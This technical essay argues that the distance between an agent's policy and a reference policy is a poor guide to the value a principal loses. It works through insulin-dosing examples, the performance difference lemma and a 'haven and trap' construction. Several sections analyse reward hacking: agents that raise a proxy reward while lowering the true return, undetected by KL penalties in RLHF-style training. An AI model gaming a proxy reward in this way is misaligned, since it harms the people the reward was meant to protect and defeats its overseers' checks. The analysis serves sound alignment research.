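# Why the distance between two policies is a poor guide to the value a misaligned agent loses

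## Policies, the distances between them, and the value a principal loses

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Any agent that acts repeatedly has a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. The *principal* is the person or group whose interests the agent ought to serve, and an agent is misaligned if its policy serves something else.

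We can measure the difference between what the principal wanted and what the agent does by comparing either behaviour or results. To compare behaviour, we take a *reference policy* (papers often write "base policy"), which is the policy the principal intended or a trusted stand-in for it, and measure how far its action probabilities lie from the agent's. To compare results, we measure how much value the principal loses when the agent acts in place of the reference policy. The distance between the policies is often a bad guide to the value lost, but people tend to use it as one because it is much easier to measure.

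### A program that doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes chronic complications over time, and too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death. *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability*, a study of patients at a Milan hospital, describes a commercial pump that automates part of the dosing. Its algorithm adjusts the background dose every five minutes to bring glucose towards a target level, but users still have to tell the pump about their meals.

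Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) formulated this task as a decision problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. Every five minutes, the controller receives a *state*, which consists of the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. (Strictly, this is only an observation, since it leaves out what the patient has eaten.) The controller then picks an *action*, the size of the next dose. A simulated body responds, and the controller receives a *reward*, the negative of a medical risk score. The score treats a reading of 70 mg/dL as exactly as risky as one of 280, so the reward penalizes lows more than highs. In one state, a policy might give no insulin with probability 0.7, half a unit with probability 0.25 and a full unit with probability 0.05.

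The *return* of a policy adds up its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Write π for the policy, R for the reward, and γ (the discount factor) for a number a little below 1. Then

J(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E averages over everything random: the policy's own choices, the meals, the noise in the sensor. Fox and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which means that a reward counts for half as much after 69 steps, or a little under six hours. The factor 1 − γ in front puts the total back on the scale of a single step. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on agents that exploit flaws in their training rewards, use this normalised form.

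*Value loss* is then a subtraction. With π₀ for the reference policy,

value loss = J(π₀) − J(π),

and both returns use the principal's own reward. The loss is negative when the agent does better than the reference, and this is not a curiosity. On 30 simulated patients, the learned controller of Fox and colleagues brought median risk down from 8.34 under a baseline algorithm to 4.24. A principal who took the baseline as the reference would record a negative loss there, and might be very happy with an agent that departs from it.

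The value a principal loses depends heavily on whose reward goes into the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues take the patient's health risk as the true reward and the money spent on insulin as the *proxy reward*, the reward the agent trains on, which only approximates the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assigns the roles in the same way. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reverse them because their patient cares about the bill, so expected cost is the true reward and health risk is the proxy. Their larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than their smaller models did, but gave more insulin to do so. A principal who cares about health gains from that change, while one who cares about cost loses. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026)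 gives the same insulin task two true rewards, one built around health and one around cost; under the cost version, avoiding a single low reading is worth about 0.4 units of insulin. The distance between two given policies is the same whichever of these rewards the principal has.

### Where a policy spends its time

The return can also be written in terms of a policy's *occupancy measure*, a form that is more useful for comparing policies. The occupancy measure, μ(s, a), is the share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later moments discounted as later rewards are. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of visits to each state-action pair. Doctors use a rough version. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* reports the percentage of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL,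 above 180 and below 70. This is an occupancy measure over states, grouped into bands and without discounting.

The return is the expected reward under the occupancy measure:

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

To get there, one only has to change the order of adding. The original formula goes through time step by step. Collect instead all the steps at which the same state and action occur. Each of them earns the same reward R(s, a), so together they contribute R(s, a) multiplied by the discounted share of time at that pair. Value loss becomes the sum of [μ₀(s, a) − μ(s, a)] · R(s, a), with μ₀ for the occupancy of the reference policy. (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so its occupancies are 100 times larger at γ = 0.99; the return is linear in them either way.)

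Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for each five-minute step is −2 in the healthy band, −20 above it and −40 below it. The reference policy keeps the patient in the healthy band 75% of the time, above it 20% and below it 5%, for a return of −7.5. The agent's shares are 60%, 38% and 2%, for a return of −9.6. The value loss is 2.1, even though the agent more than halved the time in the most dangerous band. This calculation uses only the occupancies, not the action probabilities.

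The occupancy measure also contains the policy, at least in part, because dividing μ(s, a) by the total time in state s gives the probability of action a there. If the policy never reaches a state, both quantities are zero, and the occupancy measure can't be used to determine what the agent would do there. Computing the occupancy measure from a policy is harder because it requires knowing how the world responds. The same dosing policy, for example, will produce different glucose levels in two different bodies.

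### Four distances between two coins

In a single state, the two policies are probability distributions over actions, and there are many statistical ways to compare them. In the simplest interesting case, each policy is a coin flip. For example, the reference policy Q might come up heads with probability 0.5 and the agent's policy P with probability 0.6.

*Total variation* is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. For finitely many actions it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, so here it is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) interprets it in terms of telling two hypotheses apart. Someone who sees a single flip and has to guess which of the two coins produced it can be right at most 55% of the time, which is half plus half the total variation. Some papers omit the factor of one half. Under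 the definition in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence* (2020), for example, the same coins have a total variation of 0.2.

*KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

For the coins, this is 0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8, or about 0.0201. In the other order, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0204. The first figure can be read as evidence per flip. An observer watching the agent's coin would need about 150 flips before the expected log-odds reached twenty to one against the coin being fair.

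*Chi-squared divergence* squares the relative change in probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

For the coins, this measure is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04. It also depends on the order, as *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2015) points out, and reversing the order gives about 0.042.

The choice of formula matters when one outcome is rare, though it hardly seems to with coins this close to fair. For example, an agent might raise the probability of a large insulin dose without a meal from 0.001 to 0.101. The absolute change is 0.1, as it was with the coins.

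| Measure | Heads: 0.5 → 0.6 | Large dose: 0.001 → 0.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL, agent first | 0.0201 | 0.37 |
| KL, reference first | 0.0204 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared, agent first | 0.04 | 10.01 |

Total variation is the same in both cases. Chi-squared divergence goes up by a factor of 250, because the agent has made a rare event 101 times likelier and the formula squares that factor. The *density ratio*, 101 here, is how many times likelier an outcome is under one policy than under the other. Each measure in the table takes the density ratio P(x)/Q(x), applies a convex function that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the result under Q. Statisticians call measures of this form *f-divergences*. If the agent ever does something that the reference policy never does, KL and chi-squared with the agent first are both infinite.

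### Two choices inside one number

A policy covers many states, but a report usually gives the distance between two policies as one number. Computing that number requires choosing a formula to apply in each state and a way to weight the states when averaging. Papers are often less explicit about the weighting.

Suppose that the agent and the reference policy act identically except when glucose is already low, where the total variation between them is 0.5, and that the reference policy spends 1% of its time there and the agent 20%. The distance is 0.005 averaged over the reference policy's states and 0.1 averaged over the agent's, and its largest value in any state is 0.5. Any of these three numbers could correctly be reported as the total variation between the two policies. Below, *action divergence* means a distance computed between action probabilities in each state and then averaged over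 states. A distance between two occupancy measures also reflects where the actions lead.

### Why anyone measures the distance

Measuring the value a principal loses requires the true reward, which often nobody has in a usable form. Insulin dosing is a relatively easy case, with a measurable outcome and decades of medical research behind it, yet *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) starts from the fact that no predefined reward function exists. The simplest candidate in that paper gives a reward whenever glucose is in range, and controllers trained on it sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) traces part of the difficulty to two conflicting goals, avoiding high glucose and avoiding low glucose, which any single reward has to trade off.

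Fox and colleagues used a risk score that made every reward negative, so the policy that ended the simulation soonest earned the highest total. The simulation ended when glucose reached unsafe levels, so they added a penalty of 100,000 for reaching them. A principal who had measured value loss with the original reward would have rated a fatal policy as good.

Action probabilities are far easier to obtain. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) each time it writes one, so comparing two models takes little more than running both on the same text and subtracting the log probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this ease of calculation as an advantage of action divergence, though they argue for a different measure.

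Language-model training is also where policy distance is in most common use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human judgements of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy, and a language model that chases it without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a trusted earlier version of the model, typically one that developers fine-tuned on example answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, write the objective as

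expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the weight β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given amount of drift. The agent's policy comes first in the KL term, and the reason is practical. The average then runs over answers that the model in training has just produced, so the developer can estimate it from text already at hand. The opposite order would need samples from the reference model, and developers rarely use it. As Liu and colleagues note, some recent methods drop the penalty altogether in the hope of better performance, while others keep it and periodically reset the reference.

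Even in this standard setting, the distance depends on whether it is measured per token or over the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratios add up across tokens. A model that differs from its reference by 0.02 per token, about as much as the two coins differ, is at a distance of 10 over a 500-token answer.

A principal cannot put any limit on the value loss from the distance alone, because none of the formulas contains the reward or any information about what an action does. Fox and colleagues had their trained controller give its mean dose at test time, with no randomness. Suppose a reference controller works this way, and compare it with one that always gives 99.9% of its dose and another that always gives 80%. Whenever the reference dose is above zero, both are at a total variation distance of exactly 1 from the reference,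 the maximum, because neither ever takes the same action. The first would presumably do no detectable harm. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* reports a deliberate trial close to the second, in which the developers of an experimental pump cut the dose to 80% of the algorithm's recommendation and glucose rose well above the normal range.

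## The exact relation between disagreement and value loss

The *performance difference lemma* is an exact formula that connects value loss to the two policies' action probabilities. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* while analysing an algorithm that trains a policy in small steps. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) also credits a 1960 book by Ronald Howard. The formula multiplies three factors for each state, and the value loss is the sum of these products.

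### Handing over one decision at a time

The formula uses one new quantity, the *action value* Q₀(s, a), which is the total reward the principal can expect if someone takes action a in state s and the reference policy makes every later decision. For example, a slightly wrong insulin dose can have almost the same action value as the right one, because a good reference policy would correct the error with its next few doses.

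Now take an episode of T decisions. Let the agent make the first t of them and the reference policy make the rest, and call the expected total reward G(t). Then G(0) is the reference policy's return and G(T) is the agent's, so the value loss over the episode is

G(0) − G(T) = [G(0) − G(1)] + [G(1) − G(2)] + … + [G(T−1) − G(T)].

Everything in the middle cancels. The point of writing it this way is that each bracket compares two episodes that differ in who makes a single decision. Take G(4) − G(5). The agent makes the first four decisions in both cases, so it arrives at the fifth in the same states with the same probabilities. The reference policy makes the sixth decision and all later ones in both cases. Only the fifth changes hands, and in state s that change is worth

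Σ [π₀(a|s) − π(a|s)] · Q₀(s, a), summed over the actions.

Averaging this over the states in which the agent faces its fifth decision gives G(4) − G(5). Adding all T brackets gives the value loss.

In a task that goes on indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less, the bracket for step t carries a factor of γᵗ. Collecting the steps by state then produces the agent's occupancy measure, and the lemma becomes

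J(π₀) − J(π) = Σ μ(s) · Σ [π₀(a|s) − π(a|s)] · Q₀(s, a),

where the outer sum runs over states, the inner one over actions, and μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. (Kakade and Langford's version has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), because they scale the action values down to a single step as well.) Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the indefinite case by applying the one-decision swap over and over, and *Beyond No Regret* (2021) has a short proof for episodes of fixed length. Neither needs any assumption about how similar the two policies are.

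Papers often write the lemma with advantages instead of action values. The *advantage* A₀(s, a) is Q₀(s, a) minus the average of Q₀ over the reference policy's actions in state s. Replacing Q₀ with A₀ leaves the value loss unchanged, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every action value in a state cancels out. The value loss is then the negative of the average advantage of the agent's actions.

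The value lost to a disagreement depends on how often the agent visits the state, how much probability it moves from one action to another there, and how much those actions differ in value. An action divergence measures the moved probability. It accounts for the frequency of visits only if the average over states uses the right weights, and it does not measure the differences in action value. The same holds for text. Viano and colleagues treat a language model's state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and its action as the next token, so the frequency of visits to a state is the probability that the model writes that text after the prompt.

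### One hundred decisions

Suppose every episode contains the same 100 decisions. Ninety-nine are routine choices between two equally good actions. One is a critical choice between a safe action, which loses no value, and an unsafe action, which loses 1,000. The reference policy takes each routine action with probability 0.5 and the unsafe action with probability 0.001.

Agent A copies the reference policy on every routine decision but takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1 at the critical decision. By the lemma, the routine decisions contribute nothing to the value loss, because the two policies agree there. At the critical decision, A shifts 0.099 of probability to an action that is worse by 1,000, so the value loss is 99 per episode.

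Agent B matches the reference policy exactly at the critical decision but splits 99/1 between the two actions at each of the 99 routine decisions. This moves 0.49 of the probability from one action to the other each time. The two actions have the same value, so each move loses 0.49 × 0 in value, and the total loss is zero.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| KL (agent first), average per decision | 0.0037 | 0.63 |
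| KL (agent first), largest at any decision | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Total variation, average per decision | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Total variation, largest at any decision | 0.099 | 0.49 |
| Chi-squared (agent first), average per decision | 0.098 | 0.95 |
| Chi-squared (agent first), largest at any decision | 9.8 | 0.96 |
| Value loss per episode | 99 | 0 |

The harmless agent is about 170 times further from the reference in average KL than Agent A, the harmful one. Average KL is even more misleading in longer episodes. With 9,999 routine decisions in place of 99, Agent A's average KL falls to about 0.00004, but the agent still loses 99 in value per episode.

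Taking the largest disagreement at any decision avoids this dilution, since extra routine decisions can't pull a maximum down. It still ranks the agents the wrong way round under KL and total variation. Only the largest chi-squared divergence gets the order right, and it does so because the disaster in this example happens to be rare under the reference policy. Suppose instead that the reference policy had a harmless habit that it followed 99.9% of the time, and that an agent broke the habit in one case out of ten. The chi-squared divergence would again be 9.8, with no loss at all. (Bounds on the loss can put the rarity to use, but they need a limit on the stakes as well.)

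Viano and colleagues trained something close to the artificial Agent B. They study *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act from an expert's behaviour, and they compared two methods on a synthetic task with an enormous number of equally good policies. DAgger, an established method, trains the program to reproduce the expert's actions. Their own method, OVI, trains it only to match the expert's value. OVI closed the gap in value much faster than DAgger, even though the total variation distance between its trajectories and the expert's stayed the same throughout training. DAgger's distance fell steadily, but its value caught up more slowly because it used its data to learn which of the many equally good actions this expert preferred.

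Viano and colleagues also found a practical benefit. On four standard control tasks, they gave the learner a smaller neural network than the expert's, which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. DAgger did well when the networks were equally large, but its performance fell as the learner's network shrank, down to 2 neurons per layer, and OVI did better at every size. We would expect this if some of what an expert does doesn't affect its results, though the evidence comes from small simulated problems such as balancing a pole.

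### Whose visits count

In the 100-decision episode, both policies face the critical decision every time, so the choice of state weights doesn't matter. Suppose instead that the critical decision comes up only in a dangerous state, which the reference policy reaches in 1 episode in 1,000 and the agent reaches in half of its episodes. An average weighted by the reference policy's visits then gives disagreement in that state 1/500 of the weight it gets in an average weighted by the agent's visits.

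Suppose that an earlier decision, whether to take a turn, determines whether the episode goes through the dangerous state. The reference policy takes the turn with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.5. In the dangerous state, the reference policy chooses the unsafe action with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.1, as before. The agent's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 and the reference policy's is 0.001, so the value loss is 49.999.

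The lemma divides this total between the two decisions. The agent's errors inside the dangerous state account for 0.5 × 0.099 × 1,000 = 49.5. The turn accounts for only 0.499, even though the agent would have been fine without it. Action values are calculated as if the reference policy takes over after each action, and the reference policy would lose only 1 on average in the dangerous state.

*Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) states a mirrored form of the lemma alongside the usual one. The mirrored form weights states by the reference policy's visits but uses the agent's action values, which assume that the agent makes all later decisions. The derivation is the same, except that the reference policy goes first and the agent finishes the episode. The total is also the same, but nearly all of it is now assigned to the turn, because this agent loses 100 on average once it is inside.

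| States visited by | Action values of | Cost of the turn | Cost of the error inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reference policy | 0.499 | 49.5 | 49.999 |
| Reference policy | Agent | 49.9 | 0.099 | 49.999 |
| Reference policy | Reference policy | 0.499 | 0.099 | 0.598 |

The last row takes both the visits and the action values from the reference policy, and its result is about 84 times too small. A principal may be tempted to use this estimate because they often have records of the reference policy and none of the agent. A principal who used action divergence could at least notice the turn, where the KL divergence is about 2.8. But averaged over 100 decisions, it is 0.028, far less than harmless Agent B's 0.63.

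*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) deliberately uses the combination in the last row. Its algorithm improves a policy in steps, and before each step it has data only from the old policy, so it ignores the change in which states the policy visits. This is accurate for a small enough step. If every action probability changes by order ε, the visits usually change by order ε too, and the error is a product of the two changes, of order ε². It is hard to know how small the step must be. The theory limits the largest KL divergence in any state, which would mean checking a separate constraint for every state. The paper therefore limits the average KL divergence over the old policy's states, and calls this a heuristic approximation.

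In their experiments, the average worked about as well as the maximum. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later derived a performance guarantee for the average version too. But the experiments covered simulated swimming, hopping and walking and Atari games, where a designer can watch the score and try again after a bad step. These experiments are weaker evidence about cases where one rare state accounts for nearly all the lost value.

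Kakade and Langford had already described a version of this problem, which they call a "measure mismatch". They compare the policy in training with the best possible policy. When the policy in training rarely visits certain states, better behaviour there barely changes its return, which gives training little signal to improve it. Yet the best policy might spend most of its time in those states. Their guarantee on the remaining gap weakens in proportion to the largest ratio between the two policies' shares of time in any state. They suggest starting training episodes from a wide spread of states, including ones the current policy would seldom reach.

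The right weights depend on the purpose of the measurement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) scores how well an observer can infer what a learner values, using a KL divergence that gives more weight to states the learner has visited often. One suggested weight is the square root of a state's share of past visits. The paper defends this as fair to the observer, who has had little data about the other states. This is reasonable for grading an observer, but as a measure of what a principal stands to lose, it would give too little weight to any dangerous state the learner has so far avoided.

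*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, recommends measuring disagreement on the states the learner itself reaches when nobody observes the true costs. This matches the first factor in the lemma exactly but doesn't supply the action values. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how badly that can go, using the example of a program learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. If the program drives straight off, the expert's advice from then on is to keep going straight, which is very easy to imitate. The program disagrees with the expert once and agrees perfectly for the rest of the episode, so its average disagreement is tiny. Measuring on the agent's own states lowers the average here because the disaster leads to states where agreement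 is easy.

### Weighting disagreement by what it costs

Weighting every disagreement by its advantage corrects the measure for both agents. For Agent A, the safe action at the critical decision has an advantage of +1 and the unsafe action one of −999, because the reference policy loses 1 on average. The agent's average advantage there is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 999 = −99, which is the value loss with its sign reversed. For Agent B, every routine action has an advantage of zero, so its disagreements add nothing to the value loss.

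The relation holds exactly because it restates the performance difference lemma. The signs of the advantages also matter. An agent that never took the unsafe action would gain the principal 1 per episode, but a measure built from absolute advantages would count this gain as a disagreement of 1, just as it would a loss of 1.

Action values depend on the true reward and on everything that follows an action, and a principal who knew them in every state would have little use for a policy distance. Knowing the reward alone doesn't help much. Viano and colleagues prove that in tasks with only two decisions, a learner with the exact reward function and an expert to question can still need a number of trials proportional to the number of states. The learner can see from the reward which states are good, but not which actions lead to them.

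Ross and Bagnell measure the action values by experiment. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, lets the learner act up to a random moment and tries some action there. The expert then takes over, and the algorithm records the cost of the rest of the episode. This nearly carries out the lemma's derivation in practice, with the learner acting first and the expert finishing. If the learner can find actions whose cost, when the expert finishes the episode, is close to the lowest available, its total cost will be close to the expert's, with a gap that grows only in proportion to the number of decisions.

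But someone has to try the actions to learn their effects, which is dangerous near a cliff. Ross and Bagnell allow the expert to supply an estimate instead, and think that even a crude one, such as "driving off the cliff is very expensive", may improve the result. A rough weight would be enough to distinguish Agent A from Agent B.

They also point out a weakness of relying on the expert's values. Suppose there are two roads to the goal, a short one between cliffs and a longer safe one. The expert can drive the short road without trouble, so that road has a low expected cost, and the learner takes it despite not driving well enough to stay on. The turn in the earlier example has the same problem. The loss looked small, at 0.499, because the calculation assumed that the reference policy would be driving afterwards. The lemma is still exact here, but only if the principal also counts what the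 agent goes on to do on the narrow road.

OVI doesn't observe rewards. It starts with a collection of candidate action-value functions, at least one of which must be correct. For each candidate, one can calculate how much value the learner's disagreements would lose if that candidate were correct. The largest of these losses is at least as large as the real one, so OVI trains the learner to make it small. The method works only as well as the candidates allow, and the amount of data it needs depends mainly on how many there are.

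It also needs an expert who can give advice in the states the learner reaches. Viano and colleagues construct two tasks, each with three states and two decisions, and show that a learner that chooses actions only by their estimated values fails in at least one of them, no matter how many recordings of the expert it has. The learner divides its first choice among actions that are equally good for the expert, including some the expert never takes. Under the lemma, that choice adds nothing to the loss, but it can lead to a state that appears in none of the recordings. In the task where the learner fails, it loses at least 0.25 on average, where a single decision earns at most 1.

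For language models, the closest equivalent of an action-value function may be a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of an answer rather than only its conclusion. Viano and colleagues draw this connection and argue that it helps explain why process reward models are useful in training. They leave open whether their method would work on language models.

Most reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate action values from experience, and the estimates tend to be least accurate where that experience is sparse. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, start from the performance difference lemma and replace the true action values with estimates. The resulting error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average error of the estimates over the states and actions of the *new* policy. A network trained on the old policy's experience can be accurate on average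 over that experience but badly wrong in states the old policy rarely visited. If the network estimated that the unsafe action loses 10 in value instead of 1,000, the weighted disagreement for Agent A would be 0.99 instead of 99.

Sandhu and Parr saw this kind of failure in Four Rooms, a small simulated maze. They trained an agent with PPO, a widely used algorithm that keeps policy changes small. Its value estimates were too high in parts of the maze it rarely visited, and its behaviour there got worse. Later updates steered it away from those parts, so the network received little of the data that would have corrected it, and performance collapsed after about 80 rounds of training. A variant that kept gathering data until its estimates settled, and only then changed the policy it was evaluating, found the best route. On larger benchmarks it matched or beat PPO while making much larger changes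 to that policy. This is decent evidence for their view that the underlying problem is errors in value on the states a policy change leads to, rather than the size of the change.

Gathering enough data about a rare decision can take a very long time. In the 100-decision episode, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded episodes of the reference policy contain no unsafe action, in which case they can't be used to estimate how much value an unsafe action loses. Kakade and Langford describe a more extreme case, a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal once, and until then it has no evidence that any action is better than another.

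*Stable Policy Learning* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind for choosing treatments. It compares two possible worlds that differ only in whether a treatment helps or harms one rare group. The proof makes the group rarer as the sample grows, which keeps the KL divergence between the two worlds' data at or below 0.5. Even the best method of guessing which world produced the data is then right at most 75% of the time. The benefit or harm shrinks along with the group, so the limit doesn't apply to a decision with a fixed loss of 1,000, which enough data would eventually settle.

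A principal may need much less than the full set of action values. Someone who knew only which of the 100 decisions was critical could compare the policies there and find a total variation of 0.099 for Agent A and zero for Agent B, which ranks the agents correctly. Experimenters have several ways to look for such decisions. To convert the 0.099 into a loss of 99, the principal would still need to know how much value the unsafe action loses.

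## Proof that small changes in action can produce large changes in the states reached

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no strict penalty on action divergence works in every task as a substitute for knowing the action values. They construct a small environment in which the agent's action probabilities barely differ from the reference policy's, yet the agent spends a third more of its time in a bad state. Its proxy reward also goes up, so training would favour the change.

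### A penalty fixed in advance

The theorem covers a general form of the penalised training that developers use on language models. The agent's score is

[J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)] − g(D),

where J̃ is the return under the proxy reward and D is the action divergence, averaged over the agent's own states with later steps discounted. D can be any f-divergence (an average of a convex function f of the density ratio), such as KL, chi-squared or total variation. The function g sets how heavy the penalty is. It might multiply D by 100 or take its square root, as long as it is zero when D is zero and rises with D.

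The theorem shows that a positive score doesn't guarantee a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. For every f-divergence and every g, there is a task in which some policy has a positive score and a lower true return than the reference policy.

The proxy in that task is reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and their theorem holds for any r strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

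### The haven and the trap

The environment has four states. An agent that starts in either of two fixed states stays there forever. In the third state, the haven, the agent chooses at each step whether to stay or to move to the fourth, the trap, which it can never leave. The shares of time below are for γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy's time | Agent's time |
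|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, good | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Fixed, bad | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Haven | +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Trap | −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

At each step, the reference policy leaves the haven with probability 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here, and the agent leaves with probability 0.02. The two policies are otherwise identical.

The reference policy's true return is 0, because it spends equal time at +1 and −1. The agent shifts about 4.15% of its time from a state worth +1 to one worth −1, so it loses 0.083. This is also the loss in standard deviations, because the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy has the wrong sign in the haven and the trap, so the agent's proxy return rises by the same 0.083. The fixed states raise the proxy's correlation with the true reward to 0.5, because with them the proxy agrees with the true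 reward for 75% of the reference policy's time and has the opposite sign for the other 25%.

The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.0039 in the haven and zero everywhere else. The agent spends 8.3% of its time in the haven, so the average divergence is about 0.0003. The divergence between the fair coin and the 60/40 coin from earlier is about 60 times larger. The average already weights states by how often the agent itself visits them, as the performance difference lemma requires, so it isn't small because of the wrong choice of weights.

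Lengthening the horizon makes the mismatch worse:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of leaving the haven, per step | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| KL between actions, average per step | 0.00033 | 0.000032 |
| Chi-squared between actions, average per step | 0.00084 | 0.000083 |
| KL between state occupancies | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Value loss | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The lemma explains why the loss stays about the same. The agent moves a tenth as much probability from staying to leaving, 0.001 instead of 0.01, but it now spends the equivalent of 1,000 steps in the trap rather than 100. The gap in action value between staying and leaving therefore grows about tenfold, from about 99.5 to about 999.5, which cancels the smaller change in probability.

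The proof for a general penalty works the same way. The density ratio is 2 for leaving the haven and just under 1 for staying. Leaving contributes f(2) to the divergence, but with a weight of only 1 − γ, and staying contributes almost f(1), which is zero. Both contributions vanish as γ approaches 1, while the proxy gain stays at or above (1 − r)/8 whenever γ is at least one half. So for any g, the gain exceeds the penalty when γ is close enough to 1. This holds for chi-squared divergence too, although it was largest for the harmful agent in the example of 100 decisions. It was large there because an action had become 100 times more likely, whereas here the likelihood only doubles.

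### How much the theorem rules out

In the theorem, the penalty is fixed before the task and its horizon are chosen. A developer who knows that γ is 0.99 can deter this particular agent, because any weight above about 254 on the average KL makes its score negative. At γ = 0.999, the developer would need a weight of about 2,580. Guarantees based on action probabilities therefore have to take the horizon into account. *SAT* (2026), a paper on training several language models together, gives a guarantee whose penalty includes the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)².

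The loss in this environment is also modest. It is always less than (1 − r)/6 of a standard deviation, so with a proxy whose correlation is 0.95, the principal would lose less than 0.0084 standard deviations. The theorem proves that a small action divergence doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it gives no reason to expect a disaster.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate a more worrying case in the insulin simulator, with a policy whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. The policy is more likely than the reference policy to give slightly less insulin, and their dose probabilities look much alike. But under this policy, the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. This is only one pair of policies, though the mechanism is plausible because small shortfalls in insulin can build up over many doses.

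It also matters that D is an average per step. The sum of the discounted KL over all steps barely shrinks, from 0.033 at γ = 0.99 to 0.032 at γ = 0.999. This sum is in effect the KL divergence between the two policies' whole histories, and two policies can't differ more in the states they reach than in the histories that take them there. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves, for episodes of fixed length, that the f-divergence between whole trajectories is at least as large as the one between average state-action distributions. The sum can still overstate the difference, as it does here, where the occupancies are only 0.014 apart.

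### Text has only one history

For a language model that only writes text, the summed KL and the occupancy KL are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues give two proofs of this, each using a different definition of an action.

If the whole answer counts as one action, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The model does not influence which prompts it receives, so the two policies' occupancy measures can differ only in the answers. Every f-divergence between the occupancy measures therefore equals the same f-divergence between the policies' answer distributions, averaged over prompts.

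The proof requires that the current state and action determine the next state, and that only one sequence of actions lead to each state. Text generation meets both conditions if each token is an action and the text so far is the state. It meets the first because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the randomness is in the model's choice of token. It meets the second because the state records every token in order, so the model can only reach "insulin lowers glucose" by writing those tokens in that order.

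The share of time a model spends at a given piece of text is therefore the product of its token probabilities, times a discount factor that depends only on the length. In the ratio between two models, the discount factor cancels. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging gives

KL(μ‖μ₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ · KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) ) ].

The proof depends on the logarithm, so this second result covers only KL. The proof also fails for the haven and the trap. An agent can reach the trap after 3 steps or after 300, so the time it spends there is a sum over many different histories, and the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms.

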